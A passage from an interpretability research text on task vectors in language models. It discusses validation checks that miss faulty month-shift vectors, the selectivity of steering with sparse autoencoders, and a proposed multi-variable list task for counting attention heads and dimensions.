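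All the vectors passed three common checks. The model could do the task from the examples. Vectors taken from two separate halves of the prompts pointed in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.98. And inserting a vector into a prompt without examples raised accuracy, from 8% to 26% in the worst case.

But the vectors from prompts with few months made the model name a month next to the one in the query, whatever *k* was. With examples drawn only from September to December, this happened 95% of the time. The failure was hard to see in the average accuracy because a neighbouring month is the right answer for shifts of 1 and 11, and the model already got a shift of 0 right by repeating the query. Getting those three shifts right out of 12 would give 25% accuracy, almost exactly what was observed.

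The margin in the table is the share of answers that were correct minus the share that were neighbouring months, leaving out shifts of 0, 1 and 11.

| Months in the examples | Different months per prompt | Accuracy from examples on the hardest shift | Margin with the vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 | 8.6 | 38% | +0.35 |
| Nine | 7.1 | 44% | +0.34 |
| January–June | 4.9 | 83% | −0.31 |
| July–December | 4.9 | 81% | −0.46 |
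| January–April | 3.0 | 61% | −0.70 |
| September–December | 3.0 | 54% | −0.94 |

When the prompts used fewer months, the model did better from examples but the vectors got worse, so the faulty vectors scored better on the first check. Trying 672 combinations of layer and strength didn't fix them. The checks tested whether the model could do the task, whether the vector was stable and whether it had an effect, but not which task the vector performed.

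This experiment covers one model and one family of tasks, and its negative margins come from one method of building vectors. Still, it suggests a precaution that takes almost no extra work. Researchers can name the most likely rival rule and score the vector only where it and the intended rule give different answers. In the list task, a rival might be "repeat the last word of the list in Spanish". Researchers should also report how many different inputs the examples contain.

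### Changing one concept without changing another

The list task requires a method that can change the category without changing the language. *From Isolation to Entanglement* tests how well common methods separate concepts when the correct labels are known. Mueller and five co-authors generated sentences that varied in voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. They examined the activations of Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B using probes and sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder represents an activation as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once.

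By the usual correlational measures, the autoencoders separated the concepts well. Most features responded to only one concept, though it generally took about ten features to capture a concept fully. The researchers then steered the model with the single feature that best matched each concept, and used a probe on the last layer to measure what changed. Their selectivity score is

change in the intended concept / sum of the changes in all the others.

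Average scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.84, depending on the model, the type of autoencoder and how strongly the concepts were correlated in its training data. The unintended changes therefore added up to more than the intended one. But that sum covers seven to nine other values (past tense, negative sentiment and so on), so the average unintended change was smaller than the intended one. With eight other values, for example, a score of 0.5 means that the average unintended change was a quarter the size of the intended one. Changes of that size are still enough to spoil a test in which the language should stay fixed.

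Steering two features at once produced almost exactly the sum of their separate effects, so interference between features doesn't explain the side effects. For the list task, a researcher would therefore have to change the category and check that the answer stays in German, not just show that category and language lie in perpendicular subspaces.

The study used two small models and only four concepts, so it can't show how often steering fails in general. But its probes became less reliable when two concepts had a correlation above about 0.5 in the training data, so the prompts for this test should include every combination of category and language equally often.

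### Raising the difficulty

The easiest version of the list task has one latent variable, the category, and the answer stays in English. The second version adds the language. For a third variable, each example could contain ten lists under the names of ten shops, with the answer always coming from the same shop. Researchers could then take the following steps for each version:

1. Adjust the number of examples so that accuracy is about the same in every version.
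2. For each rule, average the activations over many prompts that end in different lists, so that the individual answers largely cancel out.
3. Insert these averages into prompts whose examples have shuffled answers. Add heads, using the same search method each time, until they restore 80% of the lost accuracy.
4. Keep only the strongest directions of the residual stream, and find the smallest number that also restores 80%.
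5. Remove heads and directions from normal prompts, and find how many it takes to lose 80% of the benefit of the examples.

If accuracy is 10% with shuffled answers and 90% with normal ones, for example, the patch has to reach 74%.

No one can try every set of heads, so each count is only an upper limit on the true minimum. Using the same search and threshold throughout makes the counts comparable. A separate series of tests should add reasoning steps instead of variables, because the two kinds of difficulty may have different effects.

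For dimensions, simple algebra predicts what to expect. Suppose the model stores category and language separately, so that its average state for category *i* and language *j* is

*m* + *aᵢ* + *bⱼ*,

where *m* is the overall average. The ten vectors *aᵢ* add up to zero, so they span at most nine dimensions, and the same is true of the ten vectors *bⱼ*. Together they need at most 9 + 9 = 18. If the model can instead give each of the 100 combinations an unrelated vector, the averages can span 99.

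| Latent variables | Possible rules | Most dimensions if stored separately | Most dimensions if stored jointly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| 2 | 100 | 18 | 99 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 27 | 999 |

The values of each variable should have no natural order. Models can place numbers along a line or a curve, which may take far fewer than nine dimensions for ten values. This would make the two hypotheses harder to tell apart.

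*Transformers learn factored representations* made this kind of comparison in small transformers, using five hidden factors. Separate storage required 10 dimensions and joint storage 242. After training, 11 dimensions explained 95% of the variance. When the researchers added noise that made the factors depend on one another, the models eventually used more dimensions. Joint storage would have needed only 135 of its 242 dimensions to explain 95% of the variance. The list task would likewise need a prediction from each hypothesis of how many dimensions give 80% recovery, since 18 and 99 are only upper limits.

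A low count doesn't prove that the model stores the parts separately, because it could fit 100 unrelated vectors into a few dimensions. As a further test, researchers could estimate *m*, *aᵢ* and *bⱼ* from 80 of the 100 rules, then add up the parts for a rule they had left out, such as "animal, in Spanish". If inserting the sum makes the model name the right animals in Spanish, the model can combine the two parts. If the sums work for the 80 rules but not for the other 20, the model probably stores the combinations jointly.

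The conjecture would gain strong support if the number of dimensions rose no faster than from 9 to 18 to 27 and the number of heads rose from, say, 10 to 20 to 30 in a model with 1,000 heads. The subspace claim would fail for this task if the number of dimensions rose towards 99 and then 999, and the head claim would fail if the number of heads rose from 10 to 100 to nearly all 1,000. Either claim could hold without the other.

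If patching the whole state at the last position failed to restore 80%, researchers would have to patch several positions or layers together before counting anything. If the number of positions needed rose steeply with task difficulty, that would count against the conjecture, even with only a few dimensions at each position.

Most existing tests used open models with 70 billion weights or fewer, which are far weaker than the best models of late 2026. A weak model may fail at the harder versions, leaving no correct answers to explain. The results may also change with size. Hong and colleagues found more specialised heads in the larger of two Gemma models, while Xu and colleagues found that individual heads contributed less in larger models. Researchers should therefore run the list task on models of several sizes from one family, up to the strongest open models available, and developers could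 repeat it on their closed models. Each model should have to answer immediately, without first writing down the rule.
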